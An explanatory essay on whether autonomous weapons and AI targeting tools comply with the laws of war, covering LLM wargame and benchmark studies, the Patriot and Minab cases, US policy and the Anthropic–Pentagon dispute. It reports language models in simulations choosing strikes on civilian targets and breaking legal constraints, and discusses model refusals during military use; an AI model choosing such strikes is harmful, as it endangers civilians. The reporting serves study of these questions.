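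Llama attacked at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. With so few simulations, the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance. The share of simulated days with such attacks rose from 2.5 per cent at the start of the war to 25.3 per cent near the end. The study also estimates how many civilians each strike would kill, but its tables give different figures for the same target (86 deaths for a refugee camp in one, 64 in another), so the strike counts are more reliable.

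The list described the civilian harm each strike would cause, so the model had not failed to recognize it, and no user was demanding the strikes. The standing instruction made the model its country's decision-maker and told it to treat its choices as affecting human lives, but did not mention the law. So GPT-4o, which had refused nearly all of Mavi and colleagues' unlawful requests, chose unlawful targets itself when it had a war to win and nobody had mentioned the law. Drinkall acknowledges that a list so full of strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human comparison group, so it does not show that officers playing the same game would have behaved better.

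*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that were current early in 2026. Its 136 scenarios were adapted from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and included legal problems such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. Each model had to recommend a course of action. Three military law experts wrote checklists, which three language models used to judge the answers. Results for seven of the nine models follow.

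| Model | Where it ran | Legal constraints respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Remote servers | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Remote servers | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Remote servers | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Remote servers | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Remote servers | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Laptop | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Laptop | 31.0% | 1.5% |

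A munition could not carry the models that did best. If it loses its data link, it can use only a model that fits on board, and the small models that ran on a gaming laptop broke most of the constraints. When the researchers compressed the small models further to save memory, Llama 3.2 respected only 7.5 per cent of the constraints and still took 17 seconds on average to answer.

Models that often failed to mention the relevant legal constraint also tended to break it. Li and colleagues infer that most violations occurred because the models failed to identify the relevant rule, not because they identified it and then broke it. Disproportionate force was the most common type, at 38 per cent of violations. A "violation" here means a departure from the experts' checklist, and other lawyers might have judged some cases differently.

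The refusals again look more like company policy than legal judgement. The three commercial models refused every scenario from the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar and the scenarios no longer named the countries. The models may have recognised the wars anyway, in which case they may also have memorised lawyers' judgements of them.

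All three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models tested. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, but GPT-5.4 Pro didn't come out until March. The differences among the leading models may therefore mean little, though favouritism by the judges could hardly explain the gap between 92 and 31 per cent.

Tests also differ in what they count as compliance. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) contains 519 prompts based on American military doctrine, including rules of engagement, and reports substantial variation among 21 models. A model that does well on such a test is following the doctrine of its user's institution as well as the law.

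### Whether people correct wrong advice

*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that testing a model in isolation reveals little about targeting, and that armies should test the model together with its data, operators, command structure and pace of work. A model that errs one time in ten may be tolerable if its operators catch most of the errors, but dangerous if they approve whatever it proposes.

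In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how 558 participants in a simulated drone mission responded to a robot's advice. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire a missile. After the robot advised them, they could change their decision. The advice was random, yet participants reversed their decision in well over half the cases where the robot disagreed with them. Their final decisions were less accurate than their first ones.

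The participants had some reason to defer, because the pictures had flashed past and they were unsure of their own memories. They were not trained soldiers, but operators who must approve targets quickly from poor images are in a similar position. Suppose a reviewer working alone would spot nine in ten wrong recommendations, but gives up two thirds of these objections when the software repeats its recommendation. The reviewer would then stop only three in ten. The two-thirds rate comes from a laboratory game, and nobody has established the rate for a real targeting cell.

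Training may reduce operators' over-reliance on machine advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of human or machine advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, while those who knew more relied on it more critically. An army that gives its operators a short introduction to a targeting system might therefore make some of them worse at supervising it.

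### The Patriot in 2003

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry reported that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

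On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), nobody gave an order to fire. The crew was told to ready its launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired as soon as they were ready.

In both cases the weapon misidentified its target and did the opposite of what its users wanted. But neither mistake breached the principle of distinction, which protects civilians rather than an army's own pilots, so a weapon constrained only by the laws of war could still have attacked the Tornado. In Case C, by contrast, the commander gets exactly what he wants and the law is broken.

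The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was too automatic and recommended involving its operators more. The Tornado shootdown suggests that this alone is a weak remedy, because a person approved that shot. The investigators were unusually well placed to find the causes because they could question the crews, examine the software's criteria and reconstruct the flight paths, and because both militaries wanted to know why their own people had died.

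### Libya and Ukraine

A UN panel that monitored the arms embargo on Libya published the best-known claim about autonomous weapons in combat. Its March 2021 report described attacks a year earlier on Khalifa Haftar's retreating forces and named the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small loitering drone, among the weapons involved. It stated that these weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Newspapers took this to mean that a drone had found and attacked people on its own.

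The panel's report does not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or show that one selected its own target in these attacks. The manufacturer has said that the drone attacks only after an operator approves the target. Investigators can identify a type of drone from its wreckage, but they can rarely tell which mode it was in. The report also does not show that any such strike was unlawful, since retreating soldiers are generally lawful targets. The panel's legal finding was that the transfer of the drones had violated the embargo.

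In the most common form of autonomy in Ukraine, an operator chooses a target on a video screen, and software keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the link. By the ICRC's definition, this alone does not make the drone an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

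That figure measures whether a drone does what its operator intended, so a hit on an ambulance counts as a success if the operator aimed at it. It also leaves out possible changes in the last seconds, when the software could shift its aim from a truck to the car beside it, or the driver could climb out with his hands up after the operator has lost the link needed to call off the attack.

The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had, on a small scale, found and attacked military vehicles without human oversight. An outsider could not confirm this from a video of the explosion, because a remotely controlled drone would look the same.

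The clearest record of unlawful drone attacks in this war involves human-piloted drones. In May 2025, the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine found that Russian forces had systematically attacked civilians around Kherson with short-range drones, and that these attacks amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. The operators had live video of the people they were chasing, and Russian channels posted some of the footage online. The operators could recognize their targets as civilians and had full control of the drones, but they intended to attack civilians, so better guidance would only have made the attacks more effective.

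### Software that recommends targets

People can approve targets that software has recommended by mistake. The best-known example is Israel's use of target-recommendation software in Gaza. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. These figures come from a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which relied on six anonymous intelligence officers. The officers said that the army used a system called Lavender to rate people as likely militants, despite knowing that about one in ten of the people it marked had little or no connection to militant groups. They also said that commanders had at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter.

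The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts. If the officers were right, there were two separate problems. The one-in-ten error was a failure of recognition, which better software could reduce. The number of acceptable civilian deaths was a human policy, which would have applied even if the software had identified every fighter perfectly. The officers could describe procedures they had taken part in, but they could not show how many strikes broke the law.

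The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 has led to more official scrutiny. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the strike killed 123 children, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total at more than 150 people. The Pentagon has not released its own investigation, so what the public knows about it comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

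The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a military facility when the war began.

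American staff were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps prepare targets. Some of them relied on it to flag old or conflicting intelligence, but it failed to do so. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and nobody from the teams that assess civilian harm reviewed the site. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

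Minab therefore resembles Case A, in which a munition mistakes a civilian object for a radar, except that no weapon chose the target. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting does not establish that AI decided to attack the school. The planners apparently meant to hit a military site, so the error was in identifying the building, and it began years before the strike. It is uncertain how much the software contributed. Analysts with more time might have noticed the football pitch, but others had reviewed the building after 2019 without correcting the database.

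Whether the mistake was also unlawful depends largely on what the planners could feasibly have checked. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, but its finding is not binding, and it could not question the people who approved the target. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

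After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The Defense Department claims that new software cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in one exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate, and that nobody has independently verified the claim. The staff of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre fell from about 40 to nine during 2025.

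### Why there is no rate of lawful conduct

Both tests and battlefield records show that many errors begin well before a weapon is fired. The models in WARBENCH tended to break rules they had not mentioned, the Patriot's criteria were too broad, and the database for Minab was out of date. The evidence also shows that people in a hurry are a poor safeguard against errors that a machine presents with high confidence. But neither tests nor battlefield records show how often autonomous weapons comply with the law.

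Unlawful strikes are hard to count because lawfulness depends on what the attackers could have known, which outsiders seldom see. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, and the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38. These figures don't give a rate of unlawful strikes, because some of the deaths may have been lawful incidental harm and one unlawful strike may have caused many of them. Nobody has published how far software shaped each attack, either.

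Choosing the denominator for an error rate is equally hard. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 invasion, and Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. The Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one for every 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of the 11 objects the Patriots engaged. Drinkall's simulations have the same ambiguity. Llama attacked civilians in two thirds of its simulations, but its average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation was only about 1.4 per cent of the 252 actions the six countries could take.

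The cases are also unrepresentative. Investigators look into disasters, and hardly anyone records the occasions when a munition correctly did not attack. Researchers choose scenarios that are legally difficult rather than typical of war. According to the ICRC, armies mostly use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. A good record there would be weak evidence of how the same software would perform over a town.

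To estimate the failure rate usefully, the army would need many realistic trials in the conditions where it means to use the weapon. Even 300 independent trials with no unlawful strikes would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below about 1 per cent. If the enemy then changed its decoys or moved its radars into a town, the army would have to start the trials again.

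## How militaries and suppliers apply the law in practice

Someone must decide when a weapon has passed enough tests to be used in war. Military lawyers examine it in a weapons review. In the United States, senior officials may also have to approve an autonomous weapon, and commanders then restrict its use through their orders. If a commercial AI company supplies the software, the contract may add limits that the law doesn't require and the military didn't request.

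### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". On the usual reading, this covers only the weapon's normal or expected use. Lawyers reviewing the commander's radar munition would therefore not reject it just because a commander might one day give an order like the one in Case C.

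Lawyers can review a rifle mostly from its specifications. The lawfulness of a munition that attacks radars depends on how often its software mistakes other things for radars, so lawyers also need test results and an engineer who can explain them. They may then approve the munition on conditions, for example that it be used only with a particular library of radar signatures and only away from towns.

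Only a few states have shown that they conduct such reviews. The ICRC's 2006 guide found that a limited number had a review procedure, and researchers have since tended to count about twenty or fewer, a small fraction of the Protocol's parties. The true number may be higher, because states do not have to publish their reviews. The United States, which is not a party, has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed.

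A review covers the weapon as it was when the lawyers examined it. Suppose an update raises the munition's false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. In the earlier invented example with 5 radars and 500 civilian objects, radars would fall from 90 to 49 per cent of the munition's targets, though it would look the same and carry the same warhead. A weapon that kept learning after launch could change this much without anyone deciding to update it. Moving a weapon to new surroundings can also invalidate a review's conclusions.

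Reviewers therefore have to specify which changes require another review. Small fixes may come too often for a full review each time, but a new type of target clearly needs one. If lawyers approved a munition only for use against radars and the staff then add enemy soldiers to its target profile, as they might have in Case D, the staff are using it in a way nobody has reviewed.

Reviews also slow the delivery of weapons, which commanders dislike. In autumn 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, ordered faster approvals for weapons that stop drones. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lawyers must generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and officials who refuse a request to use such a weapon must document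 their reasons. Ten days may be plenty of time to review a jammer similar to ones the lawyers already know, but it would be a short time to review new target-recognition software unless testers had already done most of the work.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who carefully chose where and when a munition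 would operate could meet this standard without watching its camera feed.

The department must also test these weapons in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The tests have to give enough confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and that if it cannot, it will break off or request further input from the operator. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software when it behaves in unintended ways. Reprogramming calls for new tests, and the directive requires testers to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features.

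Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same both times. The third is the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before fielding. Approval lapses if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. Whether a weapon needs this review depends mostly on what it attacks and who has chosen the target.

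| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that searches an area for enemy radars | Yes | It attacks a type of target, and nobody has selected the specific ones |
| Missile fired at a particular tank formation | No | An operator has selected the group |
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | No | It defends people against fast attacks by objects |
| Autonomous jammer that disables drones | No | It applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects |

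The exemption for defensive weapons would probably cover a supervised Patriot battery protecting a base. Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003, so the exemption reflects the need for speed more than a record of safety. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review, seven years after the department introduced it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the separate legal review is still required, and the department must now notify Congress when it grants a waiver.

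The directive's standard for a weapon is largely whether it does what its users intend. The main failure it is meant to prevent is an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition also includes civilian harm beyond what is consistent with the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, so killing the bus passengers in Case B could count as one. In Case C, the munition hits exactly what the commander wants it to hit and meets every engineering requirement. The commander breaks a different provision, which requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the law of war. The directive thus makes people responsible for ensuring that the intentions a weapon carries out are lawful.

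The first version, from November 2012, used the same phrase about human judgement. Breaking Defense counted 15 pages in that version and 24 in the 2023 revision. The revision added the department's ethical principles for AI, a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews. The Arms Control Association found that it left the overarching policy unchanged and still did not explain "appropriate". Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that officials themselves called the revision a clarification.

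One small change does concern intentions. The 2012 definition of an unintended engagement, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to targets that "human operators" did not intend, whereas the 2023 text refers to "commanders or operators". Suppose an operator deliberately sends the munition against a radar without knowing that the commander's own side has captured it. The newer wording seems to cover this strike better, because the commander did not intend it.

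Donald Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive so that it ensures the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and called for annual reviews. In July the update was still pending, according to the law and policy forum Just Security. The deadline has since passed, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

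Some senators want to put parts of the directive into law, partly because a directive is easier to change than a statute. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate's armed services committee approved a defence bill in June that emphasises human judgement and responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would also require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But it does not explain what human judgement would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, so the term would remain as undefined in law as it is in the current policy.

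Some evidence suggests that projects do not always follow the department's policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed one official on each of 10 military AI projects, out of more than 300. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a memo that is weaker than a directive. But not knowing about monitoring would be a serious gap for an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, because Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before fielding.

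The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a 2024 British Ministry of Defence publication on "appropriate human oversight" and a wider British policy of "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". "Context-appropriate" leaves about as much open as "appropriate" does in the American policy, though the British wording sounds stricter. British policy also allows people to sometimes exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance, so the radar munition might satisfy both governments. A clearer difference is that Britain, as a party to the Protocol, has a treaty duty to review new weapons, while the United States reviews them under its own policy.

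### From the law to orders

Rules of engagement are a military's orders to its forces about when and how they may use force. They cannot permit anything illegal, and they are often stricter than the law. In 2009, for example, Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses, including some strikes the law would have allowed, because civilian deaths were turning Afghans against his forces.

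For the commander's munition, rules of engagement might add much more specific limits to the general duties of proportionality and precaution:

- attack only four listed types of radar, and only inside a marked boundary;
- do not attack anything within 300 metres of a public road;
- do not attack people without approval from a higher headquarters;
- break off if the video link fails.

Staff can load the first two orders into the munition as a signature library and a map. The road rule would prevent the strike in Case B without anyone having to weigh the passengers against the radar. It would also protect an enemy radar beside an empty road at night, because it replaces a judgement with a fixed distance. The third order keeps the bathing soldiers in Case D out of the target profile unless a senior officer agrees to include them. The fourth order works only if the designers have given the munition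 a link and a way to react when the link fails.

Rules of engagement therefore affect which weapons an army can use. Before a weapon is fielded, the officials who review it under Directive 3000.09 must verify that commanders can use it under the rules that apply or are likely to apply. If the usual orders in a region require a person to confirm every target, commanders cannot use a munition without a communications link there, even when the law would allow it. Such a munition also cannot receive new orders after launch, such as a ban on strikes near a road.

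Breaking these orders does not necessarily violate IHL. A soldier who attacks a lawful target 200 metres from the road has disobeyed the order but may have committed no war crime. Outsiders also have trouble checking compliance, because armies usually keep the detailed rules secret. And a government can relax the orders to the legal minimum whenever it wants, which removes their margin of safety. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his generals in September 2025 that they would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

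### The dispute over lawful use

Commercial AI companies can also use their contracts to prohibit military uses that the law allows. Anthropic supplied its Claude language models to the US military on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to remove the restrictions, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* recounts.

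Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, and he thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence. He objected that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and he offered to work with the department to improve them. He did not claim that the weapons were illegal.

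The department describes the restrictions as broader. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). If he is right, the terms would exclude much ordinary staff work as well as the final choice of target.

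In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to bar its contractors from using Claude on department work. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under one of the laws. She found that the law did not support it and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

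On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, while the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. The majority also thought that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

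Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer. Anthropic had also claimed that its terms ruled out an operation the military might carry out. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. The evidence gives this fear only limited support. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

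On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse still treated the request as undecided and thought the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the department can exclude Claude under the second law, and Michael says the department does not use Claude for "war activities".

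Other companies accepted the lawful-use standard. OpenAI reached an agreement at the end of February and published part of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction resembles Anthropic's but depends on rules that the department partly writes. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which need not mean human control of each strike.

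OpenAI added some practical protection by supplying its models only through the cloud, so a weapon that lost its data link could not use them. It also maintained that the contract refers to the policies in force at signing, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the terms. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly also accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work.

### Who may set the limits

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters choose the governments that make the law and can remove them, but they didn't elect Anthropic. If every supplier could add its own conditions, a commander might need to know a dozen companies' policies before planning an operation. Michael asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", and a supplier that excludes weapons development is a poor fit for much of the department's work.

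NSPM-11 applies this view to every supplier. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

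A lawful-use clause restrains the customer only as much as the law does, and in practice the customer interprets the law for itself. In the United States' view, the law does not require a person to approve each strike, so the clause would permit a fully autonomous attack on the bathing soldiers in Case D. It would forbid the attack on civilian vehicles in Case C, but the supplier might never find out, because armies keep their target files secret.

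Anthropic can reply that companies are normally free to decline business, and that the maker of a model often knows better than the buyer where it fails. The department should also take the reliability argument seriously, because a model too unreliable to choose targets ought to fail the tests in Directive 3000.09. The supplier's restriction adds little if those tests work, and most when officials waive the senior review, rush the tests or weaken the directive. The restriction would no longer be justified if the models became reliable enough, unless the company had another objection to autonomous weapons.

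A supplier has a stronger case for refusing before a sale than during an operation. If a company declines to supply a targeting model, the military can buy another, and the commander knows in advance that the first won't be available. If the company can decide during a campaign that an operation violates its terms, it takes over part of a decision for which the commander is legally responsible. Designating the company a supply chain risk is still a severe response, since the department could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere.

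A ban on fully autonomous weapons is also a crude substitute for the law. It would prevent a lawful strike on an isolated radar as well as the unlawful attack in Case C, yet by itself it would not stop a massacre in which a person approved every target. The company's other terms might prevent such a massacre, but only if someone enforced them.

The military could instead specify for itself which orders its models refuse. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as existing "to accomplish a lawful objective", and its objection is to changes made without the government's approval, not to limits the government has chosen. If the department trained and tested a planning model to reject orders like the one in Case C, the model would be consistent with both provisions. No supplier would have a say in the operation, but the department could later remove the refusal.

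## What states and the public accept

A government can reverse its own policies and orders more easily than it could abandon an international agreement. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013. They agree that the laws of war apply and that people remain responsible, but disagree on whether these weapons need their own binding rules.

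### The guiding principles of 2019

The 11 guiding principles that the parties adopted in 2019 are a political commitment and create no new legal duties. The first is that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including lethal autonomous ones. The second is that people remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, and that states should consider this throughout a weapon's life. In other principles, the parties call for legal reviews of new weapons, a responsible chain of human command, protection against hacking and theft, and risk assessments during design and testing.

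Military powers could accept all this without changing much. The principles don't address whether a munition should be able to carry out an order to attack every vehicle, like the one in Case C.

The principles also refer to "human-machine interaction", where campaigners would have preferred "human control". This interaction should ensure compliance with the law, but it may take different forms at different stages of a weapon's life. An officer who approves each strike would count, and so, arguably, would an engineer who chose the target radar signatures a year earlier. Under one principle, states should consider how the technology could help uphold IHL, which could cover a munition that holds its fire when its camera detects a red cross. Under another, they should avoid treating these weapons as if they were people.

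### The expert group's text

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus, spent three years on a more detailed text and adopted it on 4 September 2026. The text sets out "elements" of an agreement that may or may not become legally binding. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them the following week, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements affirm that IHL applies, require control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", and specify how people exercise both. They also include measures on risk and accountability.

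CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a superseded draft from December of that year, gives a better idea of whom such clauses address. Its main clause on compliance began "LAWS may only be used in accordance with IHL" and so governed the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Another barred states from making or acquiring weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. That clause does constrain the weapon, but only by requiring that lawful use be possible. A third prohibited attacks on civilians with these weapons and so applied to the attacker, such as the commander in Case C.

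The adopted version focuses more on use. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In den Bosch described a milder requirement that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. A commander could perhaps meet it by knowing from trials what a munition tends to hit, even if nobody could explain how its software works.

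The clause on control is the most detailed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, lists what the draft of that week included:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the weapon's use is lawful;
- limits on matters such as the type of target, the area, the time and the number of engagements;
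- assurances that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

All four are duties of the people and states behind the weapon, although the last two also require the weapon to have certain features. The third would stop the radar munition's software from adding civilian cars to its target profile on its own, but it would not stop the commander in Case C, because a person may change the profile. None of the four requires the munition to refuse an unlawful order or to respond to legal considerations at all. They would allow a built-in check for red crosses, provided a person had authorised it beforehand.

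Delegates argued for days over the word order of one phrase, which the chair changed from "human judgement and control" in earlier drafts to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control that compliance may require. Docherty wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

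The new order makes it easier to count a timer or a boundary in the software as control, while a person still has to judge whether the attack is lawful. This is partly reasonable, since a timer does limit what the munition can do. But when the bus pulls up beside the radar in Case B, the timer keeps running, and no one has to be judging whether the attack is still lawful.

States may also interpret the reference to the law differently. Human Rights Watch complains that the final text narrows the scope from all international law to IHL alone, whereas in den Bosch spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict". Britain had supported similar wording, based on an American proposal, and thought it would cover every relevant obligation. Israel wanted to refer only to IHL, to exclude duties from other bodies of law. Since the International Court of Justice has held that the right to life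 also applies in hostilities, in den Bosch's phrase could include human rights law. Neither wording covers a police drone in peacetime.

### Whether human control is a separate duty

Türkiye joined the consensus only after putting its own interpretation on record. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". The delegate added that accepting the text did not mean Türkiye considered its contents settled customary law. Lawyers who want to cite the text as proof of what states already regard as binding will have to address this statement.

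The ICRC partly agrees. It told the group that IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in each attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It derives this requirement from the existing duties to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. On this view, a commander who sends the munition to a closed military site for 20 minutes may control its effects without being able to steer it.

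An Irish proposal would have gone further by having users keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. A rule that varied with the time available would have answered this objection, since a munition that loiters for two hours gives users far more time to intervene.

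Participants also disagreed about whether the listed measures are compulsory. Canada did not regard them as obligations that must all be met. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. The ICRC insisted that every measure is required but said the details may vary, and noted that the draft set no maximum area or operating time. So even on the ICRC's reading, the text would not establish whether two hours is too long.

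Campaigners want human control for reasons that go beyond legal compliance. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that seeks a treaty, warned in August that the growing focus on compliance with international law risked downplaying the wider importance of meaningful human control. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that came closer to what the coalition wants, with a ban on using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement".

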